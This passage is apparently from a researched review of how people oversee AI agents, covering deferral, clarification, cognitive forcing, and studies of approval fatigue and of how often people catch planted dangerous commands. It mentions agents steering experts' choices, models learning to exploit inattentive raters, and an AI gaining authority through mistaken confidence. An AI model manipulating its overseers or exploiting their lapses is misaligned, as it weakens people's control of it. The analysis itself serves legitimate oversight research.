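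*CAPTURE* (2026) uses a similar comparison for agents that remember their users' preferences. Such an agent sometimes has to work out whether a user has changed their mind or an attacker has planted a false memory. It can ask the user, but asking carries a fixed penalty and the reply may be wrong. If the penalty is equivalent to a 5% chance of error and the agent would be wrong 20% of the time without asking, then asking and obeying the reply is better only if replies are wrong less than 15% of the time. An agent that weighs the reply with its other evidence can do better than one that simply obeys it. The model is mathematical and doesn't measure how accurate real replies are.

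Deferral also has a practical weakness, because the person's recorded answers reflect their workload at the time. If the trained model then sends the clerk only the strangest invoices, or ten times as many as before, those records may no longer reflect the clerk's accuracy.

### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

The same reasoning applies when a person makes the decision and the software chooses whether to offer advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this with predictions about criminal defendants. Each participant read descriptions of 50 defendants and estimated, from 0% to 100%, how likely each one was to commit another crime or miss court if released before trial. A risk algorithm made its own estimate. A second program, the advising policy, received the participant's estimate and then decided whether to show them the algorithm's.

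Noti and Chen trained the advising policy on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment. The policy learned to recognise cases where the algorithm had been closer to the truth than the person. They then recruited 1,096 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned them to five groups. The quadratic score below is 1 minus the squared error and the linear score is 1 minus the error, so higher is better for both.

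| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Quadratic score | Linear score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Always, after their own first estimate | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| When the trained policy expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 0.653 |

The last group relied on a program that already knew what each defendant had done, so its results show how much a perfect policy could gain. The trained policy gave advice on 37% of predictions and was right about whether to advise 74.1% of the time. The group that used it did better than people who always saw the algorithm's estimate. It did roughly as well as the algorithm alone, which had a better quadratic score but a worse linear one.

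People also responded more to advice that came less often. Participants who always saw the algorithm's estimate adopted it exactly in 30.5% of the cases where it differed from their own, compared with 73.5% for those advised by the trained policy. Part of that gap could be due to the policy choosing better moments, but among participants who got advice at random, those who got less of it also tended to follow it more. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. If approval requests work the same way, the bookkeeper might read each request more carefully if she gets fewer of them, though following advice is a different task from catching fraud.

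Selective advice led to fewer false alarms but more misses, a trade-off that a firm would care about and that average accuracy does not show. When Noti and Chen counted estimates above 30% as "high risk", people with selective advice wrongly labelled 22.9% of the defendants who kept to their release terms, compared with 38.0% for people who always had advice. But they missed 51.4% of the defendants who broke those terms, compared with 41.8%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each error is, which a policy trained only to improve accuracy does not take into account. The participants were ordinary online workers, and judges might react differently.

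### Working out what a question is worth

LookOut's designers gave asking a set value, but the value of a question really depends on what the software would do with the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language-model agent calculate it:

value of a question = (expected value of the best action after the answer) − (value of the best action now)

The system lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each possible answer to each question it could ask, it updates the probabilities and works out what it would do. It asks the question whose expected benefit most exceeds the burden on the user, and acts once no question's benefit exceeds that burden. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. For example, the system has no reason to ask whether an invoice is for paper or toner if the firm owes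 the money either way.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. The agent is meant to ask only when reducing that uncertainty should also help it use its tools. A score based only on reducing uncertainty could rate the toner question highly.

Dong and colleagues compared their method with agents that asked a fixed number of questions and agents that kept asking until their confidence passed a threshold. The tasks were a guessing game, medical diagnosis, choosing flights and online shopping. With a well-chosen threshold, the confidence-based agents often did about as well as the new method. But the best threshold changed with the penalty for asking a question, so someone had to keep adjusting it. In one set of tests, it fell from 0.9 with a low penalty to 0.5 with a high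 one. The new method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions without this tuning.

An agent can also learn by acting and letting the user correct it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) add the value of possible corrections to the value of acting. Their agent, REVOIR, asks only if asking is still worth more than acting. When users could correct its answers, REVOIR was the only method tested that reduced their total effort, counting both questions and corrections. In the firm, such an agent would draft a reply to a supplier without asking, since the bookkeeper can fix a draft, but would ask before making a transfer.

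In simulated cooking tasks where the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as the researchers raised their reasoning effort, so more reasoning won't necessarily make an agent ask when it should.

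Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments used language models as the users, and language models don't get bored or annoyed. Dong and colleagues also gave the twentieth question the same penalty as the first. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research in which people's results depended on when they were interrupted. Timing also matters for the agent's work. A question about the supplier's new account is much more useful before the agent has scheduled the payment than after the bank has sent it.

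### Adjusting an AI's authority as evidence comes in

An organisation may also want to decide how much weight an AI's recommendations deserve in general, and to change that weight over time. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats this as a problem of Bayesian delegation, in which the organisation updates its beliefs with each new piece of evidence and then decides how much authority to give the AI. The decision it carries out is a blend:

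decision = α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (recommendation of an established process)

If an AI recommends putting 60% of a fund into shares, the established process recommends 40%, and α is 0.25, the fund puts in 45%. The system chooses α by weighing the expected return against financial risk, the cost of human review, departures from the established process, and a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

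Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H is how uncertain the organisation is about current conditions, D is how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and C is the loss it expects. Under Dixon's assumptions, a higher Belief-at-Risk never gives the AI more authority. In simulations, this approach scored best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI was consistently poor, a simpler rule that moved straight back towards the established process did better.

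Dixon also proves that the AI can't gain authority merely by reporting more confidence, but the proof assumes that the organisation's beliefs and all its other evidence stay the same. The AI supplies some of that evidence, as probabilities for what is going on. If it wrongly puts all the probability on one possibility, H and Belief-at-Risk both fall to zero, however large the possible loss. The theorem therefore doesn't protect against an AI whose evidence is mistaken, unless something else in the system discounts that evidence.

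Blending works better for investments than for invoices, because sending a quarter of the money to a doubtful account is not a useful compromise. A firm could still apply the idea to invoices by raising or lowering the largest payment its agent may make without asking.

### When Claude Code stops itself

Claude Code already decides when to ask its user a question. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 500,000 interactive sessions, which found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1%.

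Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for its stops. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 12% to ask for missing passwords or other access. Only 11% were to get approval before an action. Most of these questions wouldn't come up in a system with only approval gates, because they concern what the agent should be trying to do.

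Claude asks more often on more complex tasks, which is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that it asks at the right moments. An agent that asked at random every few minutes would also ask more often during longer tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers. A better test would compare when Claude asked with when it should have asked. The data also come from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default, and from a product that people use mostly for programming.

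Asking a person may also be less useful than it appears if the agent steers the answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which professional analysts chose the option their agent had been assigned to favour 86% of the time. When an agent stops to offer two approaches and recommends one, the person's choice may mostly reflect the agent's preference.

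### Whether to trust the system's own estimate

All these methods depend on an estimate that the software usually makes itself. If the agent wrongly rates a payment as safe, it won't ask, and the bookkeeper will have no chance to correct it. Fraud makes this worse, because a more convincing forgery raises the agent's estimate that the payment is safe, which makes it less likely to ask.

Suppose the agent estimates a 0.98 probability that each of 100 payments is wanted. It calculates that making them all is worth 900 and asking about each one is worth 880, so it pays without asking. If only 90 of the payments were actually wanted, paying was worth 500, while asking a perfect approver would have been worth 800. The agent applied the rule correctly but ended up 300 worse off than if it had asked.

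Language models do make errors of this kind. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate when the task was guessing animals but less accurate in medical diagnosis. In the guessing and diagnosis game with the highest penalty per question, their agent scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, since it asks only when it expects to gain. Their agent therefore probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

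Dong and colleagues reply that their method still did well overall, even with imperfect probabilities. That is a reasonable defence for shopping and flights, where errors are fairly random and do little harm. It is less reassuring for payments, because a fraudster looks for cases the agent gets wrong.

The firm can also check the agent's estimates against what happened. If the agent gave each of 500 payments a 0.98 probability of being wanted, about 490 should turn out to have been wanted. The firm would have to investigate a random sample of the payments the agent made without asking, since looking only at the ones it asked about would miss its confident mistakes. This takes the bookkeeper's time, and frauds are rare enough that a small firm might wait years for a reliable answer. A good record on ordinary invoices also doesn't show how the agent would handle a careful forgery.

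Horvitz's answer was to let users control the values and thresholds. The bookkeeper could tell the agent to ask unless it was 99.9% sure, but the agent could be wrong and still pass any threshold below certainty. Anthropic presents an agent's awareness of its own uncertainty as a complement to permission rules, which seems the better way to use it. The firm could keep a fixed rule that refers new accounts to the bookkeeper and let the agent judge the rest, though she would then have to answer a question about the 15-pound refund.

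## The view that the interface should strengthen the person's own judgement

If the bookkeeper approves whatever appears on her screen, no rule for when to ask her helps much. People who hold the fifth view therefore want designers to help her judge better, even if that makes the software slower to use.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make this case most forcefully in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Two of the three argued against fully autonomous agents in 2025, and all three now argue that human oversight of today's agents is failing because developers build interfaces around the agent. The software displays reasoning, tool calls, plans and messages between components faster than anybody can read them, and then asks for approval. To answer well, the bookkeeper needs to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done, what the next step will change and how this sort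 of task tends to go wrong, but current interfaces give her little help in finding out.

She also has two jobs, getting the invoices paid and stopping bad payments, and every quick approval brings her closer to finishing the first. Meanwhile, the agent does the reading and comparing that used to keep her familiar with the suppliers. Mitchell and colleagues describe this problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

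Mitchell and colleagues also worry about training. Developers often use signs of user approval to train and evaluate agents. If tired users are quicker to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could produce more of those summaries, and users would then check even less. This could happen without any developer intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

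### What developers and employers would have to do

Some of their proposals are for developers, who control what a user sees and when. Developers could add friction at chosen points by having a user record her own decision before seeing the agent's, choose whether to see its answer at all, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a high-stakes approval. To leave her time for this, the software would automatically check whatever needs no judgement and group related actions into one review. The bookkeeper would then see a change to a supplier's record beside the payment that relies on it, instead of approving the two an hour apart.

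The remaining recommendations are for deployers, the organisations that use agents. Their staff should regularly do the underlying task without AI, and learn which errors to expect and how to notice when their own attention is fading. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work. A reviewer should know the task, should not benefit from the approval, and should not have a target for the number of items cleared. A firm with one bookkeeper has nobody to rotate her with, but it could still drop the target and have her process one morning's invoices by hand each month.

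An organisation can also measure how well the oversight is working. Software could track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether reviewers still open the supporting documents when more is at stake. It could also plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. If the firm planted 40 false invoices over a year, with payment blocked, and the bookkeeper stopped 30 of them, her catch rate would be about 0.75. Without canaries, the firm would have to guess that rate when working out what asking her is worth. Mitchell and colleagues accept that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may start aiming for a good score instead of a careful review. Even so, canaries look like the most useful item on their list for a small firm, because they don't depend on anyone's impression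 of how attentive the bookkeeper is.

Mitchell and colleagues drew most of the list from research on automation and interfaces, and they did not test its items together. Experiments on individual designs have had mixed results.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make a person think at the moment of decision. Medicine used such designs before AI research did, including checklists and a deliberate pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with AI advice. In one, people made their own choice, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

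The 199 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals. In each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and swap it for something low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them. About a quarter of the time, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and wrongly suggested replacing something else. Each participant tried two designs. For comparison, some saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

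| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

People did far worse with wrong advice than with no advice, and cognitive forcing undid a little less than half of that harm. Across all the questions, cognitive forcing made no significant difference compared with showing the advice immediately, so people probably gained slightly less from the AI when it was right. The three forcing designs also didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first is better than waiting half a minute.

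A design with no average benefit could still be worth having if it prevents the more serious mistakes. In the meal task every mistake counted the same, but paying a forged invoice costs the firm thousands of pounds, while a needless phone call takes a few minutes.

The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much each participant enjoyed thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both the half who enjoyed it more and the half who enjoyed it less to find the right ingredient. But only the half who enjoyed it more improved significantly at the complete swap, from 2% to 11% correct, while the other half went from 3% to 6%.

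Having the person decide before seeing the agent's answer is awkward to combine with an approval gate, because a request to approve a payment already contains that answer. The software would have to show the bookkeeper the invoice and the supplier's record, ask whether she would pay it, hold it or ring the supplier, and only then show the payment the agent had prepared. She would also do some of the reading that the firm bought the agent to do.

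### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller (not the Miller of the chess proposal) argues that cognitive forcing still leaves the machine's answer at the centre. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster. He says cognitive forcing still follows Bluster's approach and only adds a pause.

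He calls the alternative "evaluative AI", in which the software can narrow down the options but doesn't have to pick one. In his sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the software cuts seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, she sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then look at the evidence for and against melanoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool like this for skin cancer images.

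Miller argues that this suits how experts already think, which is to form a hunch early and then test it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better.

The software needs some way to decide what counts as evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called weight of evidence:

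weight of evidence = log [(chance of seeing this feature if the option is true) ÷ (chance of seeing it if the option is false)]

A positive weight supports the option, and a negative one counts against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of forged invoices are marked "urgent" but only 20% of genuine ones are. With natural logarithms, the word "urgent" has a weight of about 1.1 in favour of forgery. If 20% of forged invoices and 98% of genuine ones come from the supplier's usual email address, that address has a weight of about −1.6. If the two features are independent within each group, the weights add up to about −0.5, which points slightly towards a genuine invoice. The bookkeeper would see the separate weights without a verdict. If she knew that somebody had broken into the supplier's email last month, she could ignore the address, and the word "urgent" would then point towards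 forgery.

Le and colleagues asked online participants to judge from six features whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second saw only that evidence, and a third saw evidence on all three prices but no prediction. The third group made the most accurate decisions and followed wrong predictions less than the first group, but was slightly more likely to go against the AI when it was right.

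A later test found no such gain. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, had 375 people in Germany use 20 personal characteristics to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Accurate estimates could earn them up to £6. The error in the table is the average squared error, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

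| Help from the AI | Error | Seconds per decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, shown immediately | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last row is the version closest to Miller's proposal. It had the worst score, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the design does harm. People took about ten seconds longer with it than when working alone, although they didn't report a higher mental load. Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened the evidence in every round. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those without AI mentioned 3.1 of the strangers' characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. This suggests that the evidence replaced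 some of that group's own thinking, which is the opposite of what Miller wanted.

It isn't clear why the two experiments disagree. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, but automatic display brought no significant gain in Kornowicz's experiment either. Kornowicz's AI was hardly more accurate than people working alone, which left little room for it to help. He also asked for only four estimates per person, so the scores are noisy. Neither experiment used experts, and Miller meant the design for accountable people who make infrequent, important decisions and have time to explore. The invoice with new bank details is the only item in the morning's post that fits that description reasonably well.

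### Adapting the display to the person

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, changed the display from case to case, depending on whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right. Learning to defer involves a similar comparison, but in their study the person made every final decision.

Estimating the person's chance of being right is the hard part. Each participant first predicted, without help, whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Software fitted a set of simple rules to those answers, and the participant corrected any rules that didn't match their thinking. For each new case, the software found similar past cases with known answers, applied the participant's rules to them, and counted how often the rules were right, giving more weight to the closest cases. If the rules did well on those cases and the AI's confidence was low, the software favoured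 the person over the AI.

Ma and colleagues tried three displays. The first showed both estimates next to the AI's recommendation. When the person was more likely than the AI to be right, the second made them decide before seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise, it showed the answer immediately. The third always explained the AI's reasoning but hid its answer when the person was more likely to be right. They recruited 300 people and analysed the answers of 289, who each judged 20 more cases. The AI alone was right 70% of the time.

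| Display | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Both estimates shown | 75.8% |
| Order changed | 76.7% |
| Answer sometimes hidden | 75.4% |

Only the changed order was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence, though the other two came close. People also agreed with wrong advice less often when the order changed or the answer was hidden. Most ratings, including satisfaction and mental effort, showed no significant differences. This is the most encouraging of the older experiments because people did better and didn't seem to mind. However, no group had to decide first on every case, so the gain may have come from deciding first rather than from adapting the display.

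When the software favoured the person but the AI was right, people who couldn't see the AI's answer did worse than those with the other two displays. Ma and colleagues also warn that software that overestimates a doctor's ability could give the doctor false confidence in a diagnosis.

The method would be hard to use on forged invoices because it needs practice cases from each person and past cases with known answers, and the bookkeeper may have seen only one forgery in her career.

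### Questioning an AI's plan

In those experiments people judged one prediction or suggestion at a time, whereas an agent may present a whole plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on plans and drafts from GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Their 214 participants reviewed the AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. Three of the five plans had one planted error each, such as a missing step, and the draft repeated it.

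After a first look at the plan, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of its steps. Another group named the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback for the AI, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and the "what if" group accepted the most. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either exercise is better than none. On simple averages, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, but after adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Ghosh and colleagues found that it had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people who did no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues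 still recommend the assumptions exercise, which seems premature.

People who did both exercises rated them as more helpful than the other groups rated theirs, even though they did not catch significantly more errors. Overall mental load was about the same in all four groups. Ghosh and colleagues also watched and interviewed 12 people as they worked. The exercises often led them back to plan steps and source documents they had skipped, and only one person said they preferred no exercise. So the questions can change what people look at, at least when a researcher is watching. The task still differed from supervising an agent, because the plans were fixed in advance and nothing happened if a participant accepted a bad one.

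### Stepping in while the system runs

If the bookkeeper does notice a problem, she needs a way to act on it without shutting everything down. Herrmann (2026) calls this "intervenability" in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*. A person can step into an automated process, change it for a limited time or a single case, and then let it carry on. The interface should show the likely effects before she intervenes and always make clear who is in control. She should also be able to step in quickly, undo her changes, and record her reasons.

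Herrmann's example is the emergency braking system in lorries. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the system can brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it back on. He proposes a button that suspends the system for a set time. The system then comes back on and signals that it is active again.

He sorts interventions into six levels by mental effort. In the invoice example, they might look like this:

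1. Hold one payment until the supplier answers the phone.
2. Correct the account number on that payment.
3. Change a rule for that invoice only.
4. Try out a lower payment limit to see what it would stop.
5. Hold all changes of bank details during next week's holiday.
6. Do the same while working out how it will affect orders and deliveries.

Returning to normal automatically makes sense for brakes, because a lorry is safer with the system on, but it could be dangerous for payments. If the bookkeeper put a hold on the 4,800 pounds until Friday and forgot about it, the money would go out on Friday. A hold like that should end only when somebody lifts it. She also may not be able to undo a bank transfer, so seeing the effect beforehand matters more here than an undo button.

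Herrmann treats repeated interventions as a sign that the organisation should change the system permanently. He adds that many employees will only dare to reject an AI's output if their managers back them. His idea of an intervention interface remains untested. He derived the six levels from theory and knows of no complete example, only single features that work this way, such as the party mode on a heating system.

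### Whether the problem will solve itself

Mitchell and colleagues answer three arguments that none of this is necessary. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions and expects permission. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference between agents and search engines is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't adapt, and some of their evidence is users' own accounts and early brain recordings.

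Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs help but, unlike some, don't expect them to be enough. They point out that people rarely study explanations and may trust an AI more just because it offers one. The meal experiment supports this. The AI explained its suggestions, but people who saw them immediately still chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time. Better logs also don't make people less tired. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, likewise treat the interface as only one part of the problem, alongside the task, the people and the organisation, and note that a person and an AI together rarely outperform the better of the two.

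The third reason is that well-aligned AI will need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has built such a system yet and that different users want conflicting things. They add that models trained on inattentive people's ratings may learn to exploit that inattention. This is a good argument against relying on user ratings, but a weaker one against automated reviewers, which don't get tired, though they make their own mistakes.

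### Friction that people switch off

A more practical objection is that people dislike being slowed down and will find a way round it. In the meal experiment, participants rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5) than designs that showed the advice immediately (2.64). Those who liked and trusted a design most also tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. Lorry drivers switch off their brake assistants, and many Claude Code users have written broad rules that let them skip its permission prompts. A developer who adds friction may lose customers to one who doesn't.

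Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the tension. They suggest saving friction for the few decisions that need it and letting software check the rest. They add that an employer can change the conditions that make friction unbearable, such as a target for invoices cleared per hour. Breaks, rotation and canaries also keep working when a reviewer has stopped paying attention. The burden of friction is sometimes small, as with the ten seconds in Kornowicz's experiment or the changed order that Ma's participants didn't seem to mind.

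This answer is fairly convincing for an employer, who loses money if a forged invoice gets through and can choose the staff's software. It is much less convincing for people choosing their own assistant, who can pick one that never interrupts. Even at work, a person who must give a reason before every approval can type "ok" every time. The firm would probably do best to ask the bookkeeper for her own view only when a supplier's bank details change, which might happen a few times a year, and to plant an occasional false invoice to test whether asking her makes any difference.

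## Do people catch bad actions when asked to approve them?

Researchers have tested whether people catch bad actions by planting some among the actions they ask people to approve. Across these tests, people approved from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten of the bad actions they saw. The share seems to depend on how often bad actions come up, what the screen shows, and perhaps how much the person stands to lose.

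### Cockpits and hospitals

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, had 30 airline pilots each fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict: either the controller's instruction had incompatible goals, or the automation was about to carry out a sensible instruction incorrectly. The automation needed the pilots' consent, so they could have stopped it, but they often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure.

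The pilots did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Similarly, a bookkeeper who has told an agent to pay the morning's invoices expects payments, and could miss an added request to change a supplier's bank details. The pilots flew only eight descents, so tiredness from hundreds of prompts can't explain their results.

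Hospital doctors face a constant stream of software alerts when they order drugs, such as warnings about an allergy or a dangerous combination. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. An override isn't necessarily a mistake, since the patient may have taken both drugs safely for years. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined overrides in outpatient clinics and judged about half of them appropriate. So a high override rate can come from good judgement as well as inattention, and the same is true of a high approval rate for an agent's actions.

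Making an alert harder to override can stop more risky orders, but it can also delay treatment. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia. One group got a nearly blocking alert when they ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding on warfarin more likely. The other group followed the hospitals' usual practice. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the near-blocking alerts, compared with 13.5% in the other group. But the alert delayed treatment for four patients, two of whom needed the antibiotic and two the warfarin, and the researchers ended the trial early.

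A catch rate therefore means little without a count of the good actions that people or software wrongly stopped. For the firm, wrongly stopping an action would usually mean paying a genuine invoice late, which is much less serious than delaying a drug.

### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic ran the largest test with an AI agent and published it in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code's automated reviewer would become the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

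The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The human testers caught few of the automated reviewer's mistakes. They stopped only six of the 116 bad commands it let through, so requiring both to approve a command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

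The testers also got worse during a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called *approval fatigue*. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity call it a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately.

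Fatigue can't be the main explanation, though, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. Showing fewer prompts might bring a tired reviewer back to that early catch rate, which was already very poor. The decline is also a little uncertain, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. If people who click quickly reach fifty prompts more often, part of the drop reflects differences between the testers rather than fatigue.

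### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was testing its own product and chose the commands itself, and it benefits when customers let its agent work longer without stopping. Its announcement doesn't list the commands or report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so readers can't tell whether the testers made the 143 catches by paying attention or because they tended to refuse prompts in general.

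The reviewer's 89% figure is fairly believable, because the reviewer performed similarly on other material. It missed 17% of the real cases of overreach in Anthropic's earlier tests. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial cases, it missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

The human catch rate of 13.6% is harder to interpret. The testers had no stake in the code, and people who think the environment will be thrown away at the end of the day have little reason to refuse anything. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being watched, which tends to make people more careful, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a forged invoice is designed to look ordinary. The catch rate for people guarding their own work is probably higher than 13.6%, but the study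 can't show how much higher.

Anthropic's other comparison used sessions from people's own work. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and had a model grade each one for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

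These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the comparison could reverse across all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual ones and 300 automatic ones. About six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would then contain serious harm, so manual approval would have a slightly lower rate. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode is no worse than manual approval in practice, but it can't show that switching modes would halve the harm.

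### Rejected plans and interrupted sessions

By August 2026, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be right, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for it. If five in every 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all prompts. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 in every 1,000, and those 30 could include anywhere from none to all five of the dangerous ones.

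Settings files are better evidence of how people feel about the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, thirteen times the rate for single actions, so people don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them. Plans come up less often, are written in ordinary language, and concern something developers usually have opinions about. A developer who rejects a plan has read it and disagreed with it, but may simply prefer another approach. The rejection rate therefore doesn't show whether developers would notice a dangerous step, and Anthropic has not reported a catch rate for plans.

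Users can also watch an agent and interrupt it. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble.

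That is plausible, and it would be a sensible way to supervise a colleague. But some of the increase may be mechanical, since users who have turned approval off can no longer refuse a step and have to interrupt instead. People who dislike the product also tend to quit before their 750th session, so the experienced users are a selected group. More importantly, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic doesn't list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons.

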